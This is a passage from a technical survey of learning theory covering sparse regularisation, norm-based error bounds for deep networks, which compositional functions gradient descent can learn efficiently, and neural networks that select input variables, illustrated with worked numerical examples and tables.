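The ℓ1 norm is essential. Suppose the target is exactly one of m candidate units. The ℓ1 norm of its coefficients is 1 for every m. The ℓ2 norm, scaled so that it has a limit when a function spreads its weight evenly over all units, is √m. Because this penalty grows without bound, a kernel method, which penalises the ℓ2 norm, can't concentrate on a few directions. Bach finds that it adapts to linear functions but not to the other structures in the table.

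Limiting the ℓ1 norm of each unit's input weights can also select variables. If f has smoothness 1 and depends on s of the d variables, the bound is of order √s (log d/n)^(1/(s+3)) log n. So d can be much larger than n, as with the Lasso, and the bound requires no condition on the correlations between variables. But s is in the exponent, as it must be when f can be any smooth function of s variables.

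The problem is convex but computationally hard. A standard algorithm solves it by adding one unit at a time, always the one that correlates best with the current errors, but finding that unit is NP-hard in general. Bach tried several convex approximations of this step, but none preserved the bounds in polynomial time. He left open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve them.

### Sparse solutions without a penalty

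Gradient descent can also find sparse solutions without any penalty, at least in linear models. To do this, we write each coefficient as θⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and run gradient descent on u and v, starting from very small values. The model can still represent the same linear functions. Adding weight decay on u and v would give exactly the Lasso, because the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² for a given θⱼ is |θⱼ|.

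For example, take a single noiseless observation with x = (2, 1) and y = 2, which any θ with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent on θ from zero ends at (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Gradient descent on u and v with tiny steps, starting with all values at 10^(−6), ends at about θ = (1, 0.000001), close to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, (1, 0). *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) shows that gradient descent with a similar parametrisation, θⱼ = gⱼlⱼ, tends to lead to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm under certain conditions on the starting values.

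*Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) extended this to noisy data. For an orthogonal design with least squares coefficients zⱼ, a gradient step of size η multiplies uⱼ by 1 + 4η(zⱼ − θⱼ) and vⱼ by 1 − 4η(zⱼ − θⱼ). While θⱼ is small, uⱼ or vⱼ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to |zⱼ|, so large coefficients appear long before small ones.

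In the running example with n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and noise variance 1, the largest pure-noise coefficients are about 0.136. The starting value is 10^(−6), and η = 0.05.

| | After 100 steps | After 400 steps | Lasso with threshold 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| z = 0.2 | below 10^(−8) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| z = 0.136 (noise) | below 10^(−9) | 0.002 | 0 |

Stopping after 400 steps leaves both real coefficients at full size and lets in almost no noise. By step 600, the largest noise coefficients have also reached full size. The number of steps plays the role of 1/λ in the Lasso, and choosing it badly has similar consequences. This fits Schmidt-Hieber's doubts, since gradient descent helps here only if it is stopped before it fits the noise.

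For general designs, Vaškevičius and colleagues prove that stopping at the right time keeps the squared error in the coefficients to at most order σ² s log d/n, the same rate as the Lasso. If every relevant coefficient is clearly larger than the noise, the bound improves to order σ² s log s/n. In their simulations with strong signals, the method matched least squares on the true variables, while the Lasso's error grew with d.

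The proof needs a strong form of restricted isometry, the condition from compressed sensing. For independent Gaussian inputs, this requires on the order of s² log(d/s) observations, or 690 instead of 69 in the running example, ignoring constants. Simulations suggest that the method needs fewer observations than this and also works with some correlated designs that violate the condition.

The choice between implicit and explicit regularisation also affects which penalties are possible. If we write each coefficient as a product of four factors, weight decay on the factors is equivalent to a penalty proportional to |θⱼ|^(1/2), which shrinks large coefficients less than the Lasso does. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023), which studies explicit penalties like this one, notes that implicit regularisation can't reproduce such nonconvex penalties for common losses such as squared error.

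### Norms for deep networks

One hidden layer isn't enough to exploit compositions. Bach's method adapts to functions that depend on only a few projections of the input, but even h(x₁² + … + x_d²), where h is an unknown function of one variable, depends on every direction in the input space. A network with more layers could first compute the sum of squares and then learn h. To limit the complexity of such a network, one has to combine the norms of its layers.

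Bounds based on the product of these norms predate the 2020 exchange, but they are often far too large. One reason, in convolutional networks, is that a layer's weight matrix repeats each filter at every position where the layer applies it. If a filter is applied at 1,000 positions, the matrix's norm (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 32 times the filter's, and multiplying over layers compounds the excess. In 2023 Tomer Galanti, Mengjia Xu, Liane Galanti and Tomaso Poggio proved bounds that use the norms of the filters instead, for networks whose units each have few inputs. These bounds can be smaller by orders of magnitude. But the improvement comes from sparse connections, so they help little with the fully connected layers that prompted the objection.

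*How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jacot, Choi and Wen, 2024) treats a deep network as a chain of two-layer networks. Each has a hidden layer of any width and passes only a few numbers to the next. Its complexity is the sum of ‖vₖ‖‖wₖ‖ over its units, where vₖ is a vector and wₖ includes the shift. Because later networks in the chain can magnify errors, each network's complexity is multiplied by the largest slopes of all the others and by a factor for its number of inputs and outputs. The total complexity R is the sum of these products. If the training error is small enough, the prediction error is at most of order R/√n, however wide the hidden layers are.

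For a composition whose constituents have t inputs and smoothness α, this leads to a rate of n^(−2/(2+r)), where r is the largest value of (t + 3)/α among the constituents, or 2 if every value is smaller than 2. The smooth tree has r = 2.5 and a rate of n^(−4/9). Jacot and colleagues think the 3 may be an artefact of the proof. The lower limit of 2 on r, which prevents rates faster than n^(−1/2), might be a real limitation of measuring complexity by norms.

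The result makes strong assumptions: the outputs contain no noise, the width is infinite, and the network exactly minimises the training error plus a multiple of R. R includes the largest slopes, which are very hard to compute. Replacing them with a simpler upper bound makes the rate depend on the amount by which r exceeds 2, summed over all levels. With seven levels at r = 2.5, the rate slows from n^(−4/9) to n^(−4/15).

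In experiments, Jacot and colleagues used ordinary weight decay and still found rates close to the better prediction. The target function first reduced 15 variables to 3, then applied a rougher function to those 3. Deep networks learned it at a faster rate than shallow networks or kernel methods. The bound fell at about the right rate but was about 10 million times larger than the actual error.

Parhi and Nowak study a similar chain but ask what the best solution looks like. They minimise the training error plus λ times the sum of the norms of the pieces. If a solution exists, at least one is a deep ReLU network with linear connections that bypass the hidden layers and at most n² units in each of those layers, where n is the number of training examples. This extends the result for one hidden layer, but n² is a weak limit, since 1.2 million images would allow 1.4 trillion units per layer.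 The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove a convergence rate for noisy data and networks of any width above a minimum. They require the product of all the layers' norms, slightly adjusted for the shifts, to be at most P. Earlier work had shown that the estimation error is then at most of order P/√n. Their new result is how large P must be for the network to approximate a composition.

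For the tree with t = 2 and α = 2, the proof uses six hidden layers for each level of the tree, or 42 layers for 128 inputs. Every layer multiplies the norm, so the norm grows with depth. With m levels, the squared approximation error falls only as P^(−1/(2m)). Setting this equal to P/√n gives P = n^(m/(2m+1)) and a prediction error of order n^(−1/(4m+2)), which is n^(−1/30) for seven levels. Each further level doubles the number of inputs and multiplies by 16 the factor by which n must grow to halve the error.

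| Smooth tree on 128 inputs | What the theorem limits | Error falls as | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber, Kohler and Langer | Number of weights | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| Jacot and colleagues, no noise | Norms and slopes | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times |
| Huang and colleagues | Product of norms | n^(−1/30) | 1.1 billion times |

The minimax rate for arbitrary functions of 128 variables with the same smoothness is n^(−1/33). The guarantee from the product of norms is barely better, even though it assumes a tree. With 64 inputs it is worse, at n^(−1/26) against n^(−1/17). It is better only for larger d, because its exponent shrinks like 1/log d instead of 1/d. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are slower than those based on counting weights and that neither half of their argument is known to be sharp. The slow rate may therefore be due more to the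 proof than to a limitation of networks with small norms.

### Which objections remain

The objection about sparse weights does not apply to the norm-based theories, which give guarantees that exploit compositional structure even when a network has far more nonzero weights than observations. But none of these results both allows that many nonzero weights and achieves the fast rate of Schmidt-Hieber's theorem.

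The objection about constants has only partial answers. Schmidt-Hieber's fix works for additive models. For binary trees with α = 2, Huang and colleagues show that the constant in their approximation bound grows no faster than d^(7/8) log d if the bounds on the constituents stay fixed. This rules out a factor like d^d, but the exponent of 1/30 still makes the guarantee useless at realistic sample sizes.

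Ghorbani and colleagues' third objection was that a theory of deep learning should account for what stochastic gradient descent can compute, and they supported it with a training experiment. The theories for deep networks do not address this, because they assume that the best network under the penalty or constraint has already been found. Only the results for linear models with θⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and similar parametrisations follow gradient descent from its starting point to a sparse solution.

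## 2019–2026: Which compositions gradient descent can learn

Because the Lasso's objective is convex, its error bounds hold for the estimate that users get. The bounds for deep networks hold for the best network in a class, which gradient descent may not find. Since 2019, researchers have worked out how much data gradient descent needs to learn several kinds of functions. The amount depends on properties of f that do not affect the convergence rates for compositions.

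### Two functions with the same guarantee

In their comment on Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks on two functions of 500 variables. Each applies a smooth curve to a single projection θ·x, where θ is a random direction of length 1:

f₁(x) = tanh(θ·x)/0.628,

f₂(x) = (u − 3.422u³ + 2.551u⁵)/0.1275, where u = tanh(θ·x).

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The divisors give both functions a mean square of about 1. Each function applies an infinitely smooth function of one variable to a weighted sum, so the theorem gives a rate of nearly 1/n for both.

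The networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 100 units. They trained on 75,000 to 250,000 noiseless observations, with 150 passes through the data. They learned f₁ even from the smaller samples, but had difficulty with f₂ at every depth. Lack of information can't explain the difficulty with f₂, since the largest sample had 500 noiseless observations for each coefficient of θ.

### The information exponent

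The two functions differ in how they correlate with polynomials. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, and any function of z with finite variance is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. For a function of one projection, the information exponent k is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. Since tanh(z) correlates with z, f₁ has k = 1. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the constants in f₂ so that the weights are zero for degrees 1 through 4, which gives k = 5.

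*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed how k determines the amount of data needed. The paper assumes that the learner knows the curve and only has to find θ. The learner starts from a random unit vector w and uses each observation for a single gradient step, which is called online gradient descent.

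Let m = w·θ, which is 1 when w points along θ. Near m = 0, the expected squared error falls with m at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). In d dimensions, a random start has m of about 1/√d, or 0.045 for d = 500. For k = 1 the rate doesn't depend on m, but for k = 5 it is proportional to m⁴, which is about 0.000004 at the start, so the gradient contains almost no information about the direction of θ.

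A short calculation gives the number of observations, n, needed for k > 2. A step of size δ/d raises m by about (δ/d)m^(k−1), so m needs on the order of d^(k/2)/δ steps to grow from 1/√d to a fixed value such as 0.5. The noise in n gradients moves m by about δ√n/d, so δ can be at most √(d/n) if the noise is to stay below the starting value of 1/√d. Setting n = d^(k/2)/δ with the largest permitted δ gives n = d^(k−1), up to logarithms. For k = 1 the requirement is of order d, and for k = 2 it is of order d log d.

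With d = 500 and k = 5, d^(k−1) is about 6 × 10¹⁰, or 250,000 times the largest training set in the experiment. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theory assumes Gaussian inputs, a known curve and fresh data at every step, while Ghorbani and colleagues drew each input uniformly from an interval and reused the data. The uniform inputs probably matter little, because a weighted sum of 500 of them is close to Gaussian.

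Ben Arous and colleagues also found that for k ≥ 2 the initial search uses nearly all the data. Once m reaches a fixed positive value, on the order of d further observations are enough, whatever k is. Small changes to the curve can make the search much longer. Changing z³ to z³ − 3z, for example, raises the exponent from 1 to 3, and with 500 variables this raises the requirement from about 500 observations to about 250,000.

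### Parities and staircases

A multi-index model allows several directions: f(x) = h(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), where r is small and the learner knows neither h nor the directions. If the directions are coordinate axes, this is sparsity in the inputs, with s = r relevant variables. The theory is simplest when every input is −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Any function of s such variables is a weighted sum of products of them, plus a constant.

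A product of s variables is called a sparse parity, because its sign depends only on whether an odd number of them are −1. About s log d noiseless observations contain enough information to identify the variables in the product, but finding them is difficult. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the product of a wrong set of variables has zero correlation with the output, even if all but one of the variables are right. An algorithm that sees the data only through noisy averages therefore needs on the order of d^s queries. Such algorithms are called statistical query algorithms, and researchers often use them to model gradient descent.

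Other algorithms can do better when there is no noise. Learning a parity then amounts to solving a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination does quickly. But computer scientists believe that if even a small fraction of the outputs is wrong, the running time has to grow as d to a power proportional to s. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

In experiments by Barak and colleagues, gradient descent came fairly close to the limit for statistical queries. They trained many kinds of networks on parities of two to four variables out of 10, 20 or 30, and all of them succeeded within 100,000 steps with suitable settings. In most cases the error stayed near that of guessing for a long time and then fell abruptly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if training were a random search. For an idealised network, they prove that training steadily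 strengthens the weights on the relevant variables while the error barely changes.

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. In the longer function, x₁ correlates with the output, so gradient descent finds it first. x₂ doesn't correlate with the output overall, but it does among observations with x₁ = 1. A network that responds to x₁ can therefore detect x₂, and then x₃ in the same way. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single variable or pair of variables correlates with the output.

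The table shows the number of observations for d = 500, ignoring constants. Methods with fixed features, such as kernel methods, use features that do not depend on the data and fit only their weights.

| | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Enough in principle (s log d) | 19 | 19 |
| Online gradient descent on a network | 500 | 250,000 |
| Any method with fixed features (d³) | 125 million | 125 million |

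Both functions are compositionally sparse, since each takes only a few additions and multiplications of two numbers. They are also equally hard for a method with fixed features, because its requirement depends only on the function's degree.

A function has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each contains at most one variable not in the earlier ones. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer network can learn a function from on the order of d observations by online gradient descent only if the function has this property. The network can learn every function with the property this way, except some with finely balanced coefficients.

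Their follow-up, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), covers functions without the property. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any of its products adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for a staircase, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and s for a parity of s variables. With Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the variables, and each new variable counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. For a function of one projection, the leap therefore equals the information exponent.

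They conjecture that online gradient descent needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. The table's figure of 250,000 comes from this formula. They prove a version of the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network and a modified training procedure that fits one layer at a time.

In a simulation with ordinary training and 100 variables, the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned these four terms one after another, with a long plateau before each drop in the error. The formula also implies that a more complicated target can be easier to learn. A product of six variables has a leap of 6, so the formula gives 10¹⁰ steps for d = 100. Adding the product of the first three variables to the target lowers the leap to 3 and the number of steps to 10,000.

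### Reusing data and changing the loss

The information exponent and the leap describe gradient descent on the squared error with fresh data at every step. In this setting, the outputs enter the gradient only through averages of y times some function of x. If y = z³ − 3z with z = θ·x, the average of yz is zero, so the linear correlation between y and x doesn't reveal the direction θ. But the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the outputs before training would reveal θ at once.

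Taking two gradient steps on the same data has a similar effect. If a unit's weights start at zero, the first step on an observation moves them along yx. In the second step the unit's input w·x is proportional to y, so the gradient now contains y multiplied by a nonlinear function of y. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two such steps on about d observations are enough to find every direction along which the projection of x correlates with some polynomial in y. In their simulation of the target z³ − 3z, with 5,000 variables and 15,000 observations, reusing the data revealed the direction in two steps, while training on fresh data of the same size at each step did not reveal it.

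If f takes the same value at z and −z, no function of y correlates with z, so this approach needs more than a fixed number of steps on about d observations.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent that transforming the outputs can produce. It is never larger than k, and for polynomials it is at most 2. On the order of d observations always determine the direction, but they show that when k* is above 2, polynomial-time statistical query algorithms need at least about d^(k*/2). They also give an algorithm that succeeds with about this many observations.

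Their second line of evidence for the lower bound relies on the low-degree conjecture, whose general form Mao has since refuted. The statistical-query bound doesn't depend on that conjecture, but, as with noiseless parities, it doesn't cover every algorithm.

A neural network can learn a polynomial of one projection from close to the smallest possible number of observations. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent with reused data learns any such polynomial from about d observations, up to logarithms. This refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could lower the requirement only to about d^(k/2). The proof assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, with specially chosen activation functions. In a simulation, an ordinary ReLU network trained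 with repeated passes over the data learned z³ − 3z to low error from a number of observations roughly proportional to d.

The function f₂ in the experiment of Ghorbani and colleagues has a generative exponent of only 1, so a suitable algorithm can learn it easily. The function exceeds 1.1 only if θ·x lies between about 0.15 and 0.57, which happens for roughly 15% of the observations. Averaging the inputs of those observations gives a vector that points approximately along θ. With 75,000 observations, its cosine with θ should be about 0.86, and what remains is mostly a regression on one variable. Yet f₂ was hard to learn with the standard training that Ghorbani and colleagues used, even with 150 passes through the data. The theorems show that reusing data can help, but they don't guarantee that it will with ordinary settings.

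Other functions are hard for a wider range of methods. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* gives the example z² exp(−z²), whose generative exponent is 4.

With 500 variables, the example from this 2026 paper requires about 250,000 observations instead of about 500. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can also make efficient methods need far more data than is necessary in principle, even for functions with a favourable generative exponent.

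Changing the loss is another way to transform the outputs. With the absolute error, the gradient depends on the sign of the difference between the output and the prediction. For y = z³ − 3z and a prediction of zero, the average of z times the sign of y is −0.44, so gradient descent can detect the direction from the first step. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) proves that gradient queries on the absolute error are as powerful as general statistical queries, while those on the squared error can be much weaker. Some functions of s variables have a leap of s − 1 under the squared error and 1 under the absolute error.

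Transforming the outputs doesn't help with parities. If y is always −1 or 1, every function of y has the form a + by, so it adds no information. Joshi and colleagues show that the two kinds of queries are equally powerful for all such outputs.

### Fixed and learned features

Learning the staircase example requires a network that changes its features during training. Much of the early theory of gradient descent instead studied very wide networks whose weights barely move. In the limit of infinite width, training such a network is equivalent to using a kernel method with fixed features, given by the neural tangent kernel. The training problem is then convex, but the method can't adapt to a few relevant directions.

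Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, show that this kernel can also miss compositional structure when the only input variable is a point on a circle. Their target is a triangle wave with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network with L layers of two units can compute. The tangent kernel penalises high frequencies at any network depth, and it needs on the order of 4^L observations, while the best possible method needs a number that grows only polynomially in L.

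The advantage appears only for very jagged waves. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the best method is 144L⁴ observations. The kernel's requirement first exceeds this at L = 11, where the wave has 1,024 peaks. Gradient descent fails to learn the wave for moderate L, so the theorem compares the kernel with an ideal method rather than a trained network.

Ganguli and Constantinescu compared trained networks with the tangent kernel on sparse parities, and the test error of an ordinary two-layer network was 10,000 to a million times smaller than the kernel's. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well as the network or better. They also proved that there is no exponential gap between the two for smooth compositions on the circle. A compositional target therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will do better than its tangent kernel.

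### What depth adds

Multi-index models reveal little about the benefits of depth because two-layer networks already learn many of them efficiently. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that reduce the number of variables in stages. The simplest version takes d^ε projections of d Gaussian inputs, with ε between 0 and 1. It applies a polynomial of degree q to each projection, adds the results with random weights to get a single number h, and returns g(h) for some function g.

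They prove that a three-layer network, trained one layer at a time, recovers the structure in the same order. It needs about d^(1+ε) observations to find the projections, and about d^(qε) or d^(1+ε), whichever is larger, to find h. The number of observations it then needs to fit g hardly depends on d.

With d = 10,000, ε = 1/2 and q = 3, the first layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 projections, which takes about a million observations. Learning a cubic function of those 100 projections then takes about 100³ observations, also a million. A kernel method has to work with all 10,000 variables, so it needs about 100 million observations to learn a quadratic approximation of the target and 10¹² for a cubic one. Two-layer networks do better than kernels but worse than three-layer networks.

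Dandi and colleagues also describe deeper targets in which each stage combines separate blocks of the previous stage's results, as in a tree. They give a full proof only for the simplest version. In simulations, three-layer networks with all layers trained together seemed to reduce the dimension in the same way.

None of these results gives the fast rate for general compositions of smooth functions. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, state that nobody knows whether gradient descent can exploit such compositions in general without an exponentially large network or an exponential number of steps. For networks and training times of polynomial size, they can prove essentially only Stone's rate for arbitrary smooth functions. For the smooth binary tree on 128 inputs, this rate is n^(−1/33), compared with n^(−2/3) for the empirical risk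 minimiser.

If the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension, the dimension of the surface replaces d in their rate. The proof combines a very large number of small networks with random weights, and gradient descent chooses how to weight their outputs. The weights inside the useful small networks barely change during training, so the method selects among random features rather than building new ones in stages. Kohler and colleagues report an earlier result for sums of functions with at most t inputs each. For smoothness α = 1/2, a similar method reaches a rate close to n^(−1/(1+t)), which doesn't depend on d.

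### Circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn

Compositional sparsity alone can't guarantee that a function can be learned efficiently. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and colleagues, which assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. Given a one-way function, one can build a family of small circuits, one for each secret key, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An algorithm that learned to predict new outputs clearly better than chance could distinguish them, so no efficient algorithm can learn this family.

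A 128-bit key gives 2^128 possible circuits. A few hundred noiseless observations would normally be enough to identify the right one, but finding it would take far too long. All of these functions are efficiently computable and therefore compositionally sparse with t = 2, yet nobody can learn them efficiently from inputs and outputs.

Functions can be hard to learn even without many layers or a basis in cryptography. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) constructs networks with one hidden layer that statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn, whatever the loss. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers sums of polynomials, each applied to a single projection of the input. If the number of projections grows as any fixed power of d, the amount of data that statistical query algorithms need can grow as an arbitrarily high power of d, depending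 on the polynomials. Transforming the outputs works well for one projection but doesn't remove this barrier.

### Learning from intermediate steps

The hardness results assume that the learner sees only inputs and final outputs. Danhofer and colleagues point out that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there is training data for each constituent function in one of its decompositions. Each constituent has only a few inputs, so it is easy to learn separately.

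The product of 64 unknown variables out of 128, each −1 or 1, has leap 64, and the formula for online gradient descent gives about 10^133 steps. If every observation also lists the running products x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, where x₁ to x₆₄ are the relevant variables, the task splits into 63 products of two numbers, because each running product is the previous one times one more variable. The last product has the most candidate inputs, the 128 variables and 62 earlier running products. These 190 inputs form 17,955 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly, and a few dozen noiseless observations are enough to identify the right pair.

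A staircase function provides similar help without extra labels, because its output is a sum that includes the shorter products. For a parity, someone has to record the intermediate values separately and supply them as labels.

Language models can get such records from text. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. If a text writes out the steps of a calculation before the answer, as in chain-of-thought data, each step becomes a separate prediction problem. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even a linear next-token predictor can learn to compute any efficiently computable function, given a suitable dataset. But small errors add up over a long chain. A model that independently gets each of 63 steps right 99% of the time gets all of them right only 53% of the time.

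Malach's theorem also leaves open where the dataset comes from. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that large collections of text already contain many useful intermediate steps, because each part of a text tends to depend on only a few earlier parts. If nobody knows how a function decomposes, nobody can write down its intermediate values, and the learner has only inputs and outputs.

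## 2017–2026: Networks that select their input variables

Even for the easiest functions in the previous section, online gradient descent needs on the order of d observations, but studies of gene activity often measure thousands of variables in about a hundred patients. Since 2017, statisticians have adapted neural networks to such data by assuming that f depends on only a few of the d variables and is a composition of simple functions of them. The best guarantee bounds the error by the rate for compositions plus the extra error the Lasso incurs in finding the variables. But it assumes that training nearly minimises a difficult objective, and it doesn't ensure that the network selects the right variables.

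### The price of not knowing the inputs

Schmidt-Hieber's rate φ for compositions applies as n grows with d fixed, so the constant can depend on d in any way. Fan and Gu (2022) warn in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* that this constant may grow exponentially with d.

If we knew the s relevant variables, we could train the network on those alone, and the constant would depend on s instead of d. In linear models, finding the variables adds about s log d/n to the error. Yang and Tokdar showed that the same holds for arbitrary smooth functions, so the natural target for compositions is φ + s log d/n. Suppose n = 1,000, d = 10,000, s = 10, and each constituent has two inputs and smoothness 2. Then φ is 0.010 and s log d/n is 0.092, so ignoring constants, finding the variables adds about nine times as much error as learning the function.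 With d and s fixed, the two terms are equal at about 780,000 observations.

Making a network's weights sparse isn't enough to select variables. As *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) explains, a variable can still affect the output through other paths. If a random 95% of the weights in a first layer of 100 units are zero, only about 0.6% of the variables have no connection left.

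### A group penalty on the first layer

A variable drops out of a network for certain only if all its first-layer weights are zero. Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, therefore treat these weights as a group, as in the group Lasso. Let g be the network and aⱼ the vector of first-layer weights attached to variable j. For regression, they minimise

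(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + λ₀ × (sum of squared weights in later layers) + λ Σⱼ [(1 − ω)‖aⱼ‖₁ + ω‖aⱼ‖],

where ‖aⱼ‖ is the Euclidean length and ω lies between 0 and 1. The length removes whole variables, while the ℓ1 norm removes single weights. The penalty on later layers closes a loophole. Without it, training could shrink the first-layer weights and enlarge the later ones to compensate.

Each training step begins with an ordinary gradient step on the first two terms. The algorithm then soft-thresholds every first-layer weight and shortens each aⱼ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. Suppose the threshold and the fixed amount are both 0.1. The vector (0.5, −0.3, 0.05) first becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0) and then (0.31, −0.16, 0). The vector (0.15, −0.08, 0.05) becomes (0.05, 0, 0) and then zero, which removes that variable from the network.

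Feng and Simon prove that, for tanh networks of a fixed size, the error exceeds that of the best such network by at most order s^(5/2) log d/n, up to logarithms of n. Here s is the number of variables the best network uses. They assume that training finds the global minimum and that a condition similar to the Lasso's compatibility condition holds. In the running example s^(5/2) log d/n is 2.9, compared with 0.092 for the Lasso's s log d/n. Fan and Gu add that the result doesn't cover general nonparametric regression, because a network of fixed size can't approximate f ever more closely as n grows.

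Feng and Simon also tested how the excess error depends on d in simulations with 200 observations and 25 to 400 variables. They fitted it as 0.0003d + 0.031 log d plus a constant, and concluded that the logarithmic rate holds. But over this range the linear term rises by 0.11 and the logarithmic term by 0.09, so the simulations only weakly support purely logarithmic growth.

They compared the method with others on real data, including two gene-expression datasets and one on how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune receptor.

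| Prediction task | n | d | Sparse-input network | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riboflavin production (squared error) | 71 | 4,088 | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.206 |
| Leukaemia type (share misclassified) | 128 | 12,625 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.179 |
| Receptor binding (squared error) | 3,370 | 297 | 0.147 | 0.247 | 0.161 |

On the two gene-expression datasets, the network and the Lasso differ by little more than one standard error. The network is clearly better only on the binding data, where n is much larger than d and interactions between amino acids matter. Its selection there was not very sparse, averaging 154 of the 297 variables.

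### LassoNet

*LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) ties each variable to a single coefficient, as in the Lasso. The model is θ·x + g(x), a linear function plus a network. The method minimises the training error plus λ‖θ‖₁, subject to the constraint that no first-layer weight of variable j exceeds M|θⱼ| in absolute value. If θⱼ is zero, neither part of the model uses variable j. With M = 0 the method is exactly the Lasso, and with a very large M the constraint has no effect.

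A variable with no linear effect, such as x₁ in Turlach's example, can still stay in the model. With the default M = 10, a linear coefficient of 0.05 allows first-layer weights of up to 0.5, and the network can cancel the small linear term.

Training starts with all variables and no penalty, then raises λ in small steps until no variable is left. After each gradient step, an operation called Hier-Prox updates θⱼ and the first-layer weights of variable j. It chooses values that satisfy the constraint, balancing closeness to the current values against the penalty. This optimization problem isn't convex, but Hier-Prox solves it exactly by sorting the weights. The whole sequence of models takes about as long to train as a single network. Starting with few variables and lowering λ, the usual order for the Lasso, gave worse predictions because training got stuck in poor local minima.

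Unlike Feng and Simon's objective, LassoNet's has no penalty on later layers, so rescaling the weights can still shrink the penalty. Dividing a ReLU network's first-layer weights and shifts by 1,000 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 1,000 doesn't change g, but it permits a θⱼ that is 1,000 times smaller. A purely nonlinear variable can therefore stay in the network while adding almost nothing to the penalty. So the variables LassoNet selects must depend on the path that training takes, as well as on the objective.

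Lemhadri and colleagues compared four methods, including LassoNet, on six datasets of images, speech, proteins and sensor readings. They selected 50 variables with each method and trained a new network on them. LassoNet's variables gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on all six. On smartphone sensor data, accuracy was 84.9% with 50 of the 561 variables and 85.3% with all of them. On spoken letters, accuracy fell more, from 95.3% with all the variables to 88.5% with 50. All six datasets have more observations than variables, so the tests don't cover the case d > n.

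Lemhadri and colleagues prove no bound on the prediction error and provide no p-values. They recommend checking the selected variables by other means. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), which aims for more stable selections, notes that LassoNet selects variables solely by how well they predict.

### Extracting common factors first

Fan and Gu use the same kind of model as *Lasso with Latents* for strongly correlated variables, assuming that they share a few unobserved causes. They write x = Bz + u, where z contains the r common factors, B the unknown weights and u the part specific to each variable. The output is a function of the factors and s of the specific parts, plus noise. Without factors, this is ordinary regression on s relevant variables.

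Their method estimates the factors by averaging. Suppose there is one factor, and each variable equals that factor plus an independent part specific to that variable, with variance 1/3. The average of 1,000 variables then equals the factor plus an error with variance 0.0003. For several factors, the method takes several weighted averages, with weights from a principal component analysis of a small separate sample. This sample doesn't need outputs, and in one simulation eight observations were enough.

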